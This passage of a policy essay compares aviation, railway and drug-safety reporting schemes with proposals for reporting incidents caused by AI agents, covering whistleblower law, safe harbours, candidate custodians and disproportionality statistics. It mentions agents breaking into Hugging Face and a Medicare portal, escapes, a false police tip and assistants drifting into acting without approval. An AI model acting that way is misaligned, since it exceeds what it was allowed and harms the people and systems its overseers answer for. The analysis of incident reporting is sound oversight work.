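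The number of lost penalties doesn't show whether immunity weakens deterrence, however, because that depends on whether pilots fly less carefully when they expect no penalty. Neither Bond nor his critics measured that. The better defence of the FAA's terms is that fines do little to stop people mishearing a word, and anyone who breaks the rules deliberately gets no protection. Someone who is careless can use the waiver, but not twice in quick succession.

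### Engineers who report their employer

An engineer at an AI company who notices that an agent has started acting without approval is in a different position from a pilot. She has probably broken no rule, so a waiver of government penalties wouldn't help her. She needs protection from her employer, because she might fear losing her job, her shares in the company or her chances of working for one of its few competitors.

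California's SB 53 offers some of this protection. Frontier developers may not use contracts to stop covered employees from disclosing certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act, and may not retaliate against employees who do. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it a monthly update on their report, and normally brief their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

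The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A support engineer who hears from customers that the assistant has started sending emails by itself would usually not be covered. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An increase in unapproved emails is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

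Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code also protects employees in general when they disclose something they reasonably believe is illegal. It does little to protect people who report autonomy drift, because drift breaks no law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection beyond California. It would cover someone who reports a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would help an employee who saw an agent repeatedly attack outside systems, but an employee worried about a slow rise in harmless actions would struggle to describe it as a specific danger.

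Whistleblower laws are also a poor substitute for ASRS because whistleblowing usually means accusing an employer, so people save it for serious matters. Pilots use ASRS to report routine mistakes, which need not make anyone at the airline feel accused. To catch early signs of drift, an AI reporting scheme would have to protect mundane reports such as "the new version skipped the confirmation step again", regardless of how dangerous the behaviour was.

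The Aviation Safety Action Program is a model for protecting airline employees who report inside their own company. Each report goes to a committee with members from the FAA, the airline and the labour union or other employee representative. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the FAA generally takes no action against the person who sent the report if all of them accept it, but a rejected report can still lead to enforcement. The union's place on the committee gives employees some reason to trust the outcome. AI companies have almost no unions, so a developer that wanted to copy the programme would have to let its staff choose a representative some other way.

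Even good terms may not overcome people's fear of reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that, across several industries, fear of reprisal or reputational damage is a main reason people don't report, and that this fear persists even when reports are anonymous. An engineer has good reason to share it. If six people had access to a transcript and one of them had complained about it at a meeting, the others could probably guess that she sent the report even with her name deleted.

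### Safe harbours for companies

A safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who meets stated conditions from a particular legal penalty. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours to encourage AI developers to report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt, goes further and suggests protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Kolt and his co-authors would pair this protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith.

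Whether a company accepts the offer depends partly on what happens if it keeps quiet. Let p be the chance that an incident becomes public anyway, L the legal cost if it does and R the damage to the company's reputation. Staying silent then has an expected cost of p × (L + R). A report under a complete safe harbour removes L but still costs R if the public learns of it. On money alone, the company reports only if

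R < p × (L + R).

Suppose the legal cost of an incident is $7 million, the reputational cost is $3 million and the chance of discovery is 20%. Silence then has an expected cost of $2 million. Reporting with complete legal protection still carries the $3 million reputational cost, so it isn't worthwhile for the company. If the chance of discovery is 40%, silence has an expected cost of $4 million and the company should report.

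For a pilot, p is often high because controllers can see aircraft on radar, as Justin Philip Flores points out in a reader comment on Accascina's CircleID article. He argues that an AI oversight body that relies on companies to volunteer evidence has nothing comparable, so the public knows nothing until a company chooses to speak. He also doubts that legislators would offer AI companies immunity after the escapes of 2026. His first point fits the formula. A safe harbour works better when auditors can inspect logs or outsiders can trace an agent to its developer, since both raise p. Penalties for concealment would also help, because companies would have more to lose by staying silent.

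The more fundamental objection to a safe harbour is that liability makes companies careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and reduces the chance of an incident that would do $50 million of damage by ten percentage points. A company that expects to pay for the damage should buy the safeguard, because it saves $5 million on average. If a safe harbour cancels the company's liability to victims in return for a report, the safeguard spares it only some embarrassment. A safe harbour that cancels only a $1 million government fine reduces the expected saving by just $100,000, so the safeguard is still well worth buying.

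What the safe harbour covers therefore matters more than whether one exists. The FAA waives only its own penalties, and only when there was no accident. A similar rule for AI could waive the regulator's fine and bar the regulator from using the report as evidence when an attempt was blocked or an incident harmed nobody. Victims would keep their right to compensation. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach could go ahead under such a rule, because the breach harmed an outside company and so resembles an accident more than a near miss.

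Some of the FAA's conditions are hard to apply to a company. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI removed its agents' safeguards on purpose but did not intend the break-in, so a regulator would have to decide whether the violation was deliberate or inadvertent. The five-year condition suits a pilot, who may make one reportable mistake in several years. A developer that runs millions of tasks a day could lose its protection in the first month and then have no reason to report for the rest of the five years. A better condition might deny immunity only for repeated failures of a kind the developer had promised to fix.

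GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because the effect of immunity can't be isolated from the aviation figures, since several things changed at once in 1976. A regulator could isolate it by offering the safe harbour for only some types of incident, while keeping the form, deadline and recipient the same for all of them.

A safe harbour would do little to encourage reports of drift, because a developer whose assistant sends more emails without asking has usually broken no rule and faces no penalty to waive. It may still stay silent for fear that customers would object or that legislators would write new rules. Eisenbraun suspected that some pilots avoided ASRS for a similar reason, because they thought identifying problems would lead to more regulation. Confidentiality could ease that worry if it were possible to hide which developer had reported.

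### Hiding one developer among a handful

NASA can conceal an airline pilot's identity because there are so many other pilots. Very few companies build the most capable AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the members of an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. With so few companies, removing a company's name from a report may do very little to conceal its identity.

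Suppose four developers contribute to a scheme and the custodian publishes a report about "a leading developer". An outsider has a one in four chance of guessing which developer it was. A competitor in the scheme knows the report isn't its own, so it has a one in three chance. If the report mentions a coding agent that received an update in the second week of March, and only one of the other developers released one then, the competitor knows the source. A journalist with a list of release dates could probably work it out too.

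The custodian could remove the date and type of product, or wait a year to publish. Another common safeguard in statistics is to publish only results that combine figures from several contributors. But averages can hide changes in individual products. If one developer's agents go from taking 10% of their actions without approval to taking 30%, while another's go from 30% to 10%, the average for two equally busy products stays at 20%, and customers of the first product would never learn of the change.

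A custodian could instead keep the names private but use them in its own analysis. It would compare each developer's releases, then publish a statement such as "two of the four developers reported a rise of more than ten percentage points". That would warn the public without naming anyone, but all four developers would face questions from reporters and customers. The two without such a rise would have a strong reason to say so, and doing so would identify the others.

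For this purpose the drug model seems better than the aviation one. The public would learn which product and release had a problem, while the engineer who reported it and the customers whose work revealed it would stay anonymous. Companies would not volunteer for this, so it would need a legal duty like the one on drug manufacturers. Explanations of embarrassing mistakes could still go through a confidential channel, since the lesson may be useful even if nobody knows who made the mistake. Accascina favours a similar division, with individual reports confidential and the lessons public. He was discussing an industry proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, SAFE lists removing identifying details among its principles but has not yet put this into practice, and it offers no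 formal safe harbour.

### Customers' data in the logs

A pilot chooses what to write in a report, but an agent's log records whatever the agent read and did. For an AI office assistant, that may include salaries, medical notes and messages from people who never agreed to use the product. If the assistant sends an email without approval, the evidence is the email itself, which belongs to the customer.

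Deleting names from such a log is not enough to hide people's identities. A message about redundancy terms for "our only Norwegian-speaking accountant in Leeds" identifies her without naming her. NASA's analysts remove identifying details one report at a time, but agent transcripts are vastly more numerous and can be far longer than a pilot's account. Software could remove most of the identifying details, but someone would have to check how much it missed. Some business customers also negotiate terms under which the developer keeps no logs of their use. This protects their data, but it means the developer has no logs to examine after an incident.

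Counting drift requires much less information than explaining an incident. The developer could report that the agent emailed an outside recipient without approval, which release was running, and whether approval prompts were on. None of this requires the text of the email. An investigator who wanted to know why the agent sent it would need more detail and could ask the customer for permission to read that one transcript.

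To measure drift, an analyst has to follow the same customers from one release to the next. Otherwise a rise in unapproved actions might only mean that more adventurous customers had joined. The ASRS identity strip would not allow this, because once NASA returns the strip, it can't contact the pilot again or tell whether two reports came from the same person. That suits a system designed to collect one honest account of one event. The code that a drug company assigns to each patient is a better model, since a later biopsy result can be added to the original report without revealing the patient's name. A developer could likewise give each customer a code and keep the key linking codes to names to itself. The key would have to stay secret for as long as the comparison continued, and until the developer destroyed it, a hacker or a court order could still reveal the names.

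## Who holds the reports: regulators, neutral bodies and industry groups

A developer can guard the key to its own customers' codes, but a scheme that collects reports from several developers needs somebody else to hold them. In aviation, that custodian is NASA. Admirers of ASRS usually call NASA neutral, which can mean four things:

- It has no power to punish the people who report to it.
- It has no commercial stake in what they report.
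- Its staff are competent to analyse the reports.
- Its funding is secure, so nobody who dislikes its findings can starve it of money.

An organisation can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a small charity might pose no threat to anyone and have nothing to sell, but still have no one who can understand an agent's transcript.

### Why the FAA handed its reports to NASA

In May 1975 the FAA opened a programme for pilots to report their own mistakes. The FAA also licensed pilots, wrote the rules, investigated violations and decided the penalties. It offered to waive penalties for pilots who reported, but they had to trust that one part of the agency would not tell another and that the next administrator would keep the promise. Few took the risk, and their caution looks reasonable in hindsight because an administrator tried to abolish the waiver in 1979.

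The FAA soon gave up on this arrangement. In August 1975, three months after its programme opened, it signed an agreement with NASA, which began receiving reports the following April. NASA suited the role because it could not fine anyone and already employed researchers who studied why flight crews make mistakes. It hired a contractor, Battelle, to staff the office, and a committee drawn from pilots', controllers' and other aviation groups advised it.

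NASA has three advantages as a holder of aviation safety reports: it has no power to punish the people who report, it has no commercial stake in selling aircraft or tickets, and its analysts have worked in aviation.

ASRS's weak point is its funding, which comes from the FAA. An administrator who thinks the agency learns nothing new from ASRS, as Langhorne Bond did in 1979, has an obvious reason to spend the money elsewhere.

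A funder could also weaken the scheme by paying for too few analysts, without changing its confidentiality or breaking any promise to reporters. If two analysts each spend ten minutes on every report, 10,000 reports a month take over 3,300 hours, or the time of about 20 full-time staff, not counting calls to pilots. If the FAA paid for only ten, reports of hazards would go unread for longer.

### Drug regulators and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre

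Drug monitoring mostly lacks this kind of neutrality. The FDA approves drugs, collects reports of harm from them and can withdraw approval. It has many competent staff and sells no medicines, although fees from drug companies fund much of its work on drugs.

Most American reports also pass through the manufacturer, which has a bigger commercial stake than anyone. A doctor who calls a company about a case of liver failure relies on it to record evidence against its own drug. The company also decides which follow-up questions to ask beyond those the FDA requires.

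The Uppsala Monitoring Centre is more like NASA. It is a non-profit foundation that has run the WHO's international database since 1978, and it can't ban a drug or fine a company. But much of its income comes from licences for WHODrug, its dictionary of medicines, and drug companies are among the buyers. A company annoyed by a safety signal could in theory cancel its licence, but the threat is weak because the company needs the dictionary for its own dealings with regulators.

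However, Uppsala's neutrality does little to make reporters feel safe. Reports reach it from national centres, most of which belong to a regulator or a health ministry, so the authority a reporter might fear has usually read the report before Uppsala receives it. Uppsala's independence helps later, when its analysts can publish a pattern they see across many countries even if no national regulator has acted.

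### When neutrality matters

Doctors report to the FDA without a neutral custodian because the FDA doesn't license doctors and normally can't punish one for a patient's reaction. Manufacturers have more to fear from the FDA, but the law requires them to report. Pilots fear the FAA and don't have to report most mistakes. This suggests that neutrality matters most when reporters fear the recipient and reporting is voluntary.

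The Aviation Safety Action Program is an exception to the first half of that rule, since pilots use it even though the FAA and their employer both see the reports. Written terms and a union representative on the review committee protect pilots here, as NASA's independence does elsewhere, so neutrality is not the only way to remove the fear of reporting.

In 2012, British inspectors found that the Swiss drug company Roche had collected some 80,000 reports through an American patient support programme without checking whether they described adverse reactions. More than 15,000 of the reports mentioned a death, though illness may have caused many of those deaths. The European Medicines Agency later concluded that the lapse had not changed the balance of benefits and risks for the medicines involved.

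Mandatory reporting clearly failed here, but a neutral body would probably not have done better. Nobody showed that Roche held the reports back because it feared who would receive them. The inspectors found the reports because they had the power to inspect the company's files, a power that a neutral body like NASA lacks.

The Hugging Face breach is a harder test. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which can fine developers, and the office then opened an investigation. The investigation may well have been justified, but the next company in this position will probably have its lawyers write the report. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what engineers knew and when, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use as readily as another developer could.

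A legal duty to report can substitute for a neutral body when an inspector could check the facts, such as which system an agent entered and when. It works poorly when the useful part of the report is an engineer's account of a bad decision.

### Copies of ASRS on railways and in hospitals

The Federal Railroad Administration began the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a trial in 2007. A federal statistics office handled the reports at first, and NASA later took over. NASA removes identifying details and passes each report to a team at the worker's own railway. The team, made up of managers, union representatives and federal officials, looks for the cause and recommends a fix.

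An interim evaluation for the railway agency compared one trial site before and after the scheme began. Crews moved 31% more railway cars between incidents, which means roughly 24% fewer incidents per car moved (1/1.31 ≈ 0.76). That is a good result, but it came from a single site that had volunteered, and a railway willing to volunteer may have been improving already. The review team also started at the same time as the reporting, so the evaluation can't separate the effect of a neutral custodian from the effect of managers and unions meeting.

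C3RS has had more trouble with recruitment than ASRS, which was open to every American pilot from the start because the FAA's promise covered them all. On the railways the employer does much of the disciplining, so each company has to agree not to discipline workers for mistakes they report, which helps explain why so few have joined. The largest freight railways stayed out for years. After a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, they said they would join, but then argued for the right to discipline workers who reported the same mistake repeatedly. Norfolk Southern began taking part in 2024 with about 1,000 workers.

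An AI scheme would be more like C3RS than ASRS in this respect, because an engineer who reports a careless setting has more to fear from her employer than from any government agency. NASA's reputation would not protect her unless her employer had agreed to take part in the scheme.

NASA also ran a patient-safety reporting system for Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, under an agreement signed in May 2000. The department already had an internal system, which staff used far more. The lower use doesn't necessarily mean that the NASA system failed. Staff may have trusted the internal system and rarely needed an outside fallback, or they may hardly have known that NASA's existed.

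The internal system also let a hospital see which ward a report came from, so it could send someone to look at the equipment and talk to the nurses. Once NASA had removed those details, a report could still warn other hospitals but was less useful for fixing the problem on that ward. The same conflict would arise with reports about AI agents, because investigators need the transcript, which usually identifies the company.

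### What custodians give back

People are more likely to keep reporting if they can see that someone reads the reports. ASRS shows them this through its alerts, its public database and its monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, which retells a few reports on a theme such as misheard clearances.

Drug regulators share less of the reporter's own account than NASA does, but they have more power to fix the problem. The FDA issues public safety notices and publishes a quarterly list of the potential signals it is examining. Since 2007 it has also been able to order a company to change a label. NASA can only notify others of a problem, for example by telling an airport that its lights are confusing.

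NASA's lack of power is tolerable because it can warn the FAA about a dangerous procedure, and the FAA can change it. The FAA is also the reason pilots want a neutral recipient. A custodian for AI reports would have no such partner in the United States. Fischer and Presta note that no federal law there clearly requires companies even to report these incidents. If a developer ignored the custodian's alert, the custodian could do little except publish the alert.

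Companies now mostly decide for themselves what to report to the public and when. The security company Manifold examined 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the results. The median delay between an agent's first action and the disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24% of the incidents and gave the exact model and version in only 12%. Manifold sells protection against such agents and chose what counted as complete, so the percentages are rough. Even so, the low rate of version reporting makes autonomy drift hard to track, because a report that omits the version can't be used to compare one release with the next.

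A central custodian could ask every company for the same details and pass a warning to more than one of them. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends such a body partly because outside researchers who find a flaw often tell only one developer, even when other companies' models share it.

### Three candidates for AI

An industry alliance, a government centre and a club of developers could each do some of NASA's job.

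| Candidate | Power to punish | Commercial stake | Competence | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | None in law | High, since many members sell AI or security products | Strong in cybersecurity | Not settled in the announcement |
| NIST's AI centre | None, but other agencies could use what it learns | None | Strong, since it tests advanced models | Federal budget |
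| Frontier Model Forum | None | Very high, since the members are the developers | Strong | Member companies |

### SAFE

SAFE is a proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach. Contributors from member organizations, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, drafted the proposal. The non-profit Linux Foundation published it for comment on 4 August, in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), and named ASRS as an example to follow.

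Members would report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions and the permissions it had. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out most of the proposed timetable:

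- Tell affected organisations as soon as possible.
- Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- Publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate.
- Give an update on repairs within 90 days.

Customers would hear of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

These deadlines are demanding by current standards. OpenAI knew by 12 August 2026 that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal. If the four days run from discovery, SAFE would have had a report by 18 August, more than three weeks before Australia heard anything. Under the draft, an agent's belief that it was in a simulation also "does not remove the duty to report it". This rule is sensible because the agents in the 2026 cases often seem to have believed that they were in one.

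SAFE resembles ASRS less than its drafters suggest. ASRS analysts read what pilots choose to write, and the system excludes accidents. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the harness, the software through which an agent acts, is like an aircraft's flight recorder, and that experts could study it after an accident. ASRS doesn't use flight recorders; airlines pool recorder data in a separate programme run by the non-profit MITRE. SAFE would collect reports from companies, under deadlines and with logs attached, which is closer to what drug manufacturers must do, except that joining SAFE is voluntary.

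It would also lack the pilot's reward for reporting, because the draft contains no formal safe harbour. The alliance is relying on security companies' existing habit of sharing information about attacks. Julien Soriano, a deputy security chief at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That habit may not extend to incidents caused by a company's own agents. Security companies can share information about a criminal gang without admitting fault, but a company that reports a break-in by its own agent is describing something it may have to pay for.

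The alliance has tried to address the worry about commercial control. In September, Nvidia moved it to the Linux Foundation. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) welcomes the move because a single company had largely directed the alliance until then. The draft calls for independent governance in which no vendor controls the findings.

This keeps Nvidia from running SAFE alone, but it doesn't remove the members' shared interests. SAFE would recommend security controls based on the reports, and several of the companies that drafted it sell security controls. NASA's analysts, by contrast, have nothing to sell to pilots. The companies might honestly conclude that an incident called for better monitoring software when giving the agent fewer permissions would have solved the problem for less money.

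The other problem is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not belong to the alliance, though Microsoft and Mistral do, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Hugging Face could have told SAFE that someone had broken in, but OpenAI held the transcripts that explained why. When asked in October whether the alliance was merely symbolic, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford pointed to the number of participants and said that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds more companies. The number of members matters less than whether the alliance includes the few developers whose agents have caused most of the known trouble.

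SAFE had not started work when Weatherford spoke, as far as public information shows. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in September.

Even a fully staffed SAFE would detect little autonomy drift, because its reporting triggers are mostly about security. The model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip used a public form, so it may not have accessed anything without authorisation. An office assistant that stops asking before it sends emails fits the triggers even less. Reports of near misses might help more. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*) that these would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes accounts of agents that tested a boundary and failed. But they would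 help track drift only while the boundaries stayed the same.

### Whether industry should lead

Accascina, the pilot who reported his own mistake to ASRS, complains in his CircleID article that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and the draft gives no role to an international public institution. He thinks this matters because whoever runs the exchange will decide what counts as an incident and which lessons become public.

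He compares it with the internet's system of names and addresses. In 1998 the US government proposed handing management of that system to the private sector. The resulting organisation, ICANN, worked well enough technically, but arguments about its legitimacy lasted until the government gave up its remaining oversight role in 2016. Accascina, who contributed to the 1998 policy paper, thinks the mistake was assuming that accountability and international participation could be added later without much trouble, rather than choosing private leadership.

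The main arguments for letting industry lead are its speed and knowledge. SAFE's draft appeared a week after the alliance formed, while the federal guidance on control incidents came in mid-October and covered only training and testing in detail. Companies know what their logs contain and can change a form in an afternoon. Companies under government investigation may also report more frankly to an exchange that those governments don't control.

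That last point is fair, but it is a reason to exclude regulators, not all public bodies. NASA is a public body, and it is useful to pilots because it neither regulates them nor competes with their employers. Industry can't meet the second condition, however quickly it works.

Accascina proposes letting institutions such as the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, help define the categories and distribute the lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. That would make SAFE more open, and his proposal to publish lessons by default would help developers outside the alliance. But the people reading the confidential reports would still answer to the members, so SAFE would still lack a neutral body like NASA.

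### NIST's AI centre

The centre at NIST is the strongest candidate for that public body. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following the administration's change of terminology. NIST sets standards and does not regulate AI companies. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the centre has run secure tests on the most advanced models, so its staff should be able to read a transcript and ask the right questions.

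The October guidance already names the centre as one of two recipients for voluntary reports, but the other belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency. Because the guidance is voluntary, it can't stop a prosecutor from using what a company sends. A federal regulation stops the FAA from using ASRS reports, and Congress or a regulator would have to make a similar rule for AI reports before a cautious lawyer would let an engineer write freely.

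The White House is also building a separate channel. According to Hoefer, its Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design the process. The Pentagon is a large customer for AI, so even without formal power to fine a developer, it could hurt one by cancelling a contract. A company might therefore hesitate to report an incident to an official there.

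NIST has not yet set up anything like ASRS, but it plans a group in which organisations can exchange lessons about incidents, according to MeriTalk. A centre like ASRS would also need money for readers. At the rate assumed earlier for near misses, four developers could send 12,000 reports a month. If each transcript took an hour to read, the centre would need about 75 full-time readers, so it would have to read only a sample or use software to sort the reports first.

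### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the only candidate whose members are known to share information already. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a voluntary agreement that its member companies signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot, so the Forum includes the big developers that SAFE lacks.

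They share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as ways round their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving its defences. The Forum set up legal safeguards so that meetings between competitors would not break antitrust law.

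This can work without a neutral custodian because each member that warns the others about a new attack can expect warnings in return, and admits little by doing so. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures and outsiders cannot check the claim. Its *Progress Update* mentions guidance and test data on requests that could be harmless or dangerous, and a planned trial of sharing information with companies outside the Forum.

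The Forum argues that near misses and other early warnings usually belong in voluntary channels like this one, and that a company will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. Both points have some force, but a company using such a channel would be telling its competitors about its near misses, and its customers would not hear about them. A developer whose new release interrupts users less often might also see that as a selling point and be reluctant to tell competitors how it came about.

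The list of dangerous capabilities includes "model autonomy", which differs from autonomy drift. The term covers only abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. It would not cover an assistant that now sends half of its emails without asking, even if every member's product had changed in the same way over the same year.

SAFE and the Forum also depend on membership, and many people who build agents belong to neither. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting that covers them. They write that by early 2026 people had downloaded and deployed hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for environments without constraints. They also cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models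 running on ordinary local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. No large developer would have a transcript of the worm's activity, so the owner of an infected computer might be the only person able to report it. That owner would need a custodian that accepts reports from anyone, as ASRS does from any pilot.

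## What can be inferred from reports alone

A custodian that accepts reports from anyone soon holds more than its staff can compare by eye. Gailmard and colleagues hope that a reporting system for AI would reveal patterns of misuse and degradation that appear only through repeated real-world use. Drug regulators look for such patterns with disproportionality analysis, in which they check whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on the other products.

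The method doesn't require knowing how many people took a drug, which a regulator often doesn't know. It uses the number of reports of each kind that the regulator has received about that drug and about all others.

### The two-by-two table

The analyst sorts every report in the database into one of four boxes:

| | Event of interest | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
| This product | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

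The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of this product's reports by its share of everyone else's:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)].

Evans, Waller and Davis developed the measure using Britain's Yellow Card reports in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). They required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4 for a signal, and many analysts still use this rule. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from those expected if product and event were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more a little less than one time in 20.

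Suppose a custodian holds 10,500 reports about AI agents. Of the 500 about one release, 30 describe an out-of-scope action, such as an agent paying an invoice when its user had only asked for a summary. Of the 10,000 about all other releases, 200 do. The shares are 6% and 2%, so

PRR = 0.06/0.02 = 3.0.

With N for the total number of reports, chi-squared is

N(ad − bc)² / [(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)] ≈ 36.

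A stricter version that corrects for small counts gives about 34. The release passes all three tests easily, so someone should read the 30 reports.

Two other measures use the same table. The reporting odds ratio compares odds instead of shares, (a/b)/(c/d), and is 3.1 here. The information component is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports. With 30 reports observed and 11 expected, it is about 1.5. Its usual form pulls the result towards zero when counts are low, so that a couple of chance reports don't raise an alarm, as *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data* explains.

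The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of measure, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). A low threshold produces too many false alarms for staff to handle, while a high one delays or prevents the detection of real reactions.

### What a flag is worth

Evans and his co-authors tried their rule on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and another 13% were probably symptoms of the illness being treated. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The rule is useful for deciding what to read first, but not every signal can be treated as a danger.

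Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so diabetes drugs attract reports of pancreatitis whether or not they cause it. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, call this confounding by indication. AI reports would have a close equivalent. A coding agent that can run commands has more opportunities to exceed its task than a chatbot that only writes text, so out-of-scope actions could make up a larger share of the reports about it even if its underlying model were more careful.

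The PRR also depends on what else people report, so a PRR of 3.0 does not mean that the release exceeds its instructions three times as often as others. Suppose a fault makes the release crash and 1,000 users report it. The 30 out-of-scope reports are now 2% of 1,500 reports instead of 6% of 500, and the PRR falls to 1.0, even though the agent is as prone to overreach as before.

Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 randomly selected disproportionality studies, many of which overstated the evidence that a drug caused the event. The number of such studies has risen steeply because the databases are open to everyone. In *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) say that misreadings cause unjustified alarm and obscure true signals. A public database of AI incidents would probably attract similar papers that rank developers.

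### When every product changes together

Suppose that out-of-scope actions become more common in reports about everyone else's agents. The release still has 30 such reports out of 500, but the other agents now have 600 out of 10,000. Both shares are 6%, so the PRR is 1.0, chi-squared is zero, and the flag disappears even though the release has not improved.

The same thing happens if the whole industry changes at once. If the share is 2% for every product in January and 6% for every product in December, the PRR is 1.0 in both months. Autonomy drift could easily take this form, because developers compete for the same customers, who tend to prefer agents that interrupt them less.

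Drug databases have some protection against this problem because they cover thousands of unrelated medicines. If every drug in one class harmed the heart, reports about antibiotics and skin creams would still show the usual share of heart complaints. Analysts lose this protection when they narrow the comparison. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that a cancer drug that damages the heart may stand out in the full database but look normal beside other cancer drugs, several of which do the same. A database that covers only AI agents allows only this kind of narrow comparison.

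The comparison is even less reliable when one product dominates the reports. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate supplied 51.3% of the reports in the comparison pool, so its own side effects largely determined what counted as normal. The study notes that serious distortion of this kind is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. An AI database would be smaller, and one or two developers might supply most of its reports.

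One remedy is to compare a release with earlier data. Dividing December's 6% by January's 2% gives a ratio of 3.0 again. The European Medicines Agency describes several ways to track reports over time and finds them appealing in theory, but notes that researchers have done little to test how well they work.

A historical comparison can also miss a gradual change if the analyst keeps adding recent releases to the baseline. For example, if the share of out-of-scope reports grows by 20% with each release, a custodian who compares each release with all earlier releases combined may miss the trend.

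| Release | Out-of-scope share of its reports | Average share for all earlier releases | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | none | none |
| 3 | 2.9% | 2.2% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.7 |
| 8 | 7.2% | 3.7% | 1.9 |
| 9 | 8.6% | 4.1% | 2.1 |

These invented figures assume that every release attracts the same number of reports. The PRR first reaches 2 at the ninth release, when the share is more than four times what it was at the start. With a new release every three months, that takes two years. If the baseline were the first release alone, the PRR would have passed 2 at the fifth, so the custodian should choose a baseline and keep it.

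### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

The limb defects that thalidomide caused were so rare in other babies that a doctor could recognise the pattern among his own patients. Reports are still the best source for harms of this kind. Modern examples are torsades de pointes, an unusual disturbance of the heart rhythm, and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, both of which make doctors suspect a drug almost at once.

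Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused additional heart attacks, which are already common. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and doctors prescribed it to people with arthritis because it was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Merck's VIGOR trial, reported in November 2000, compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group.

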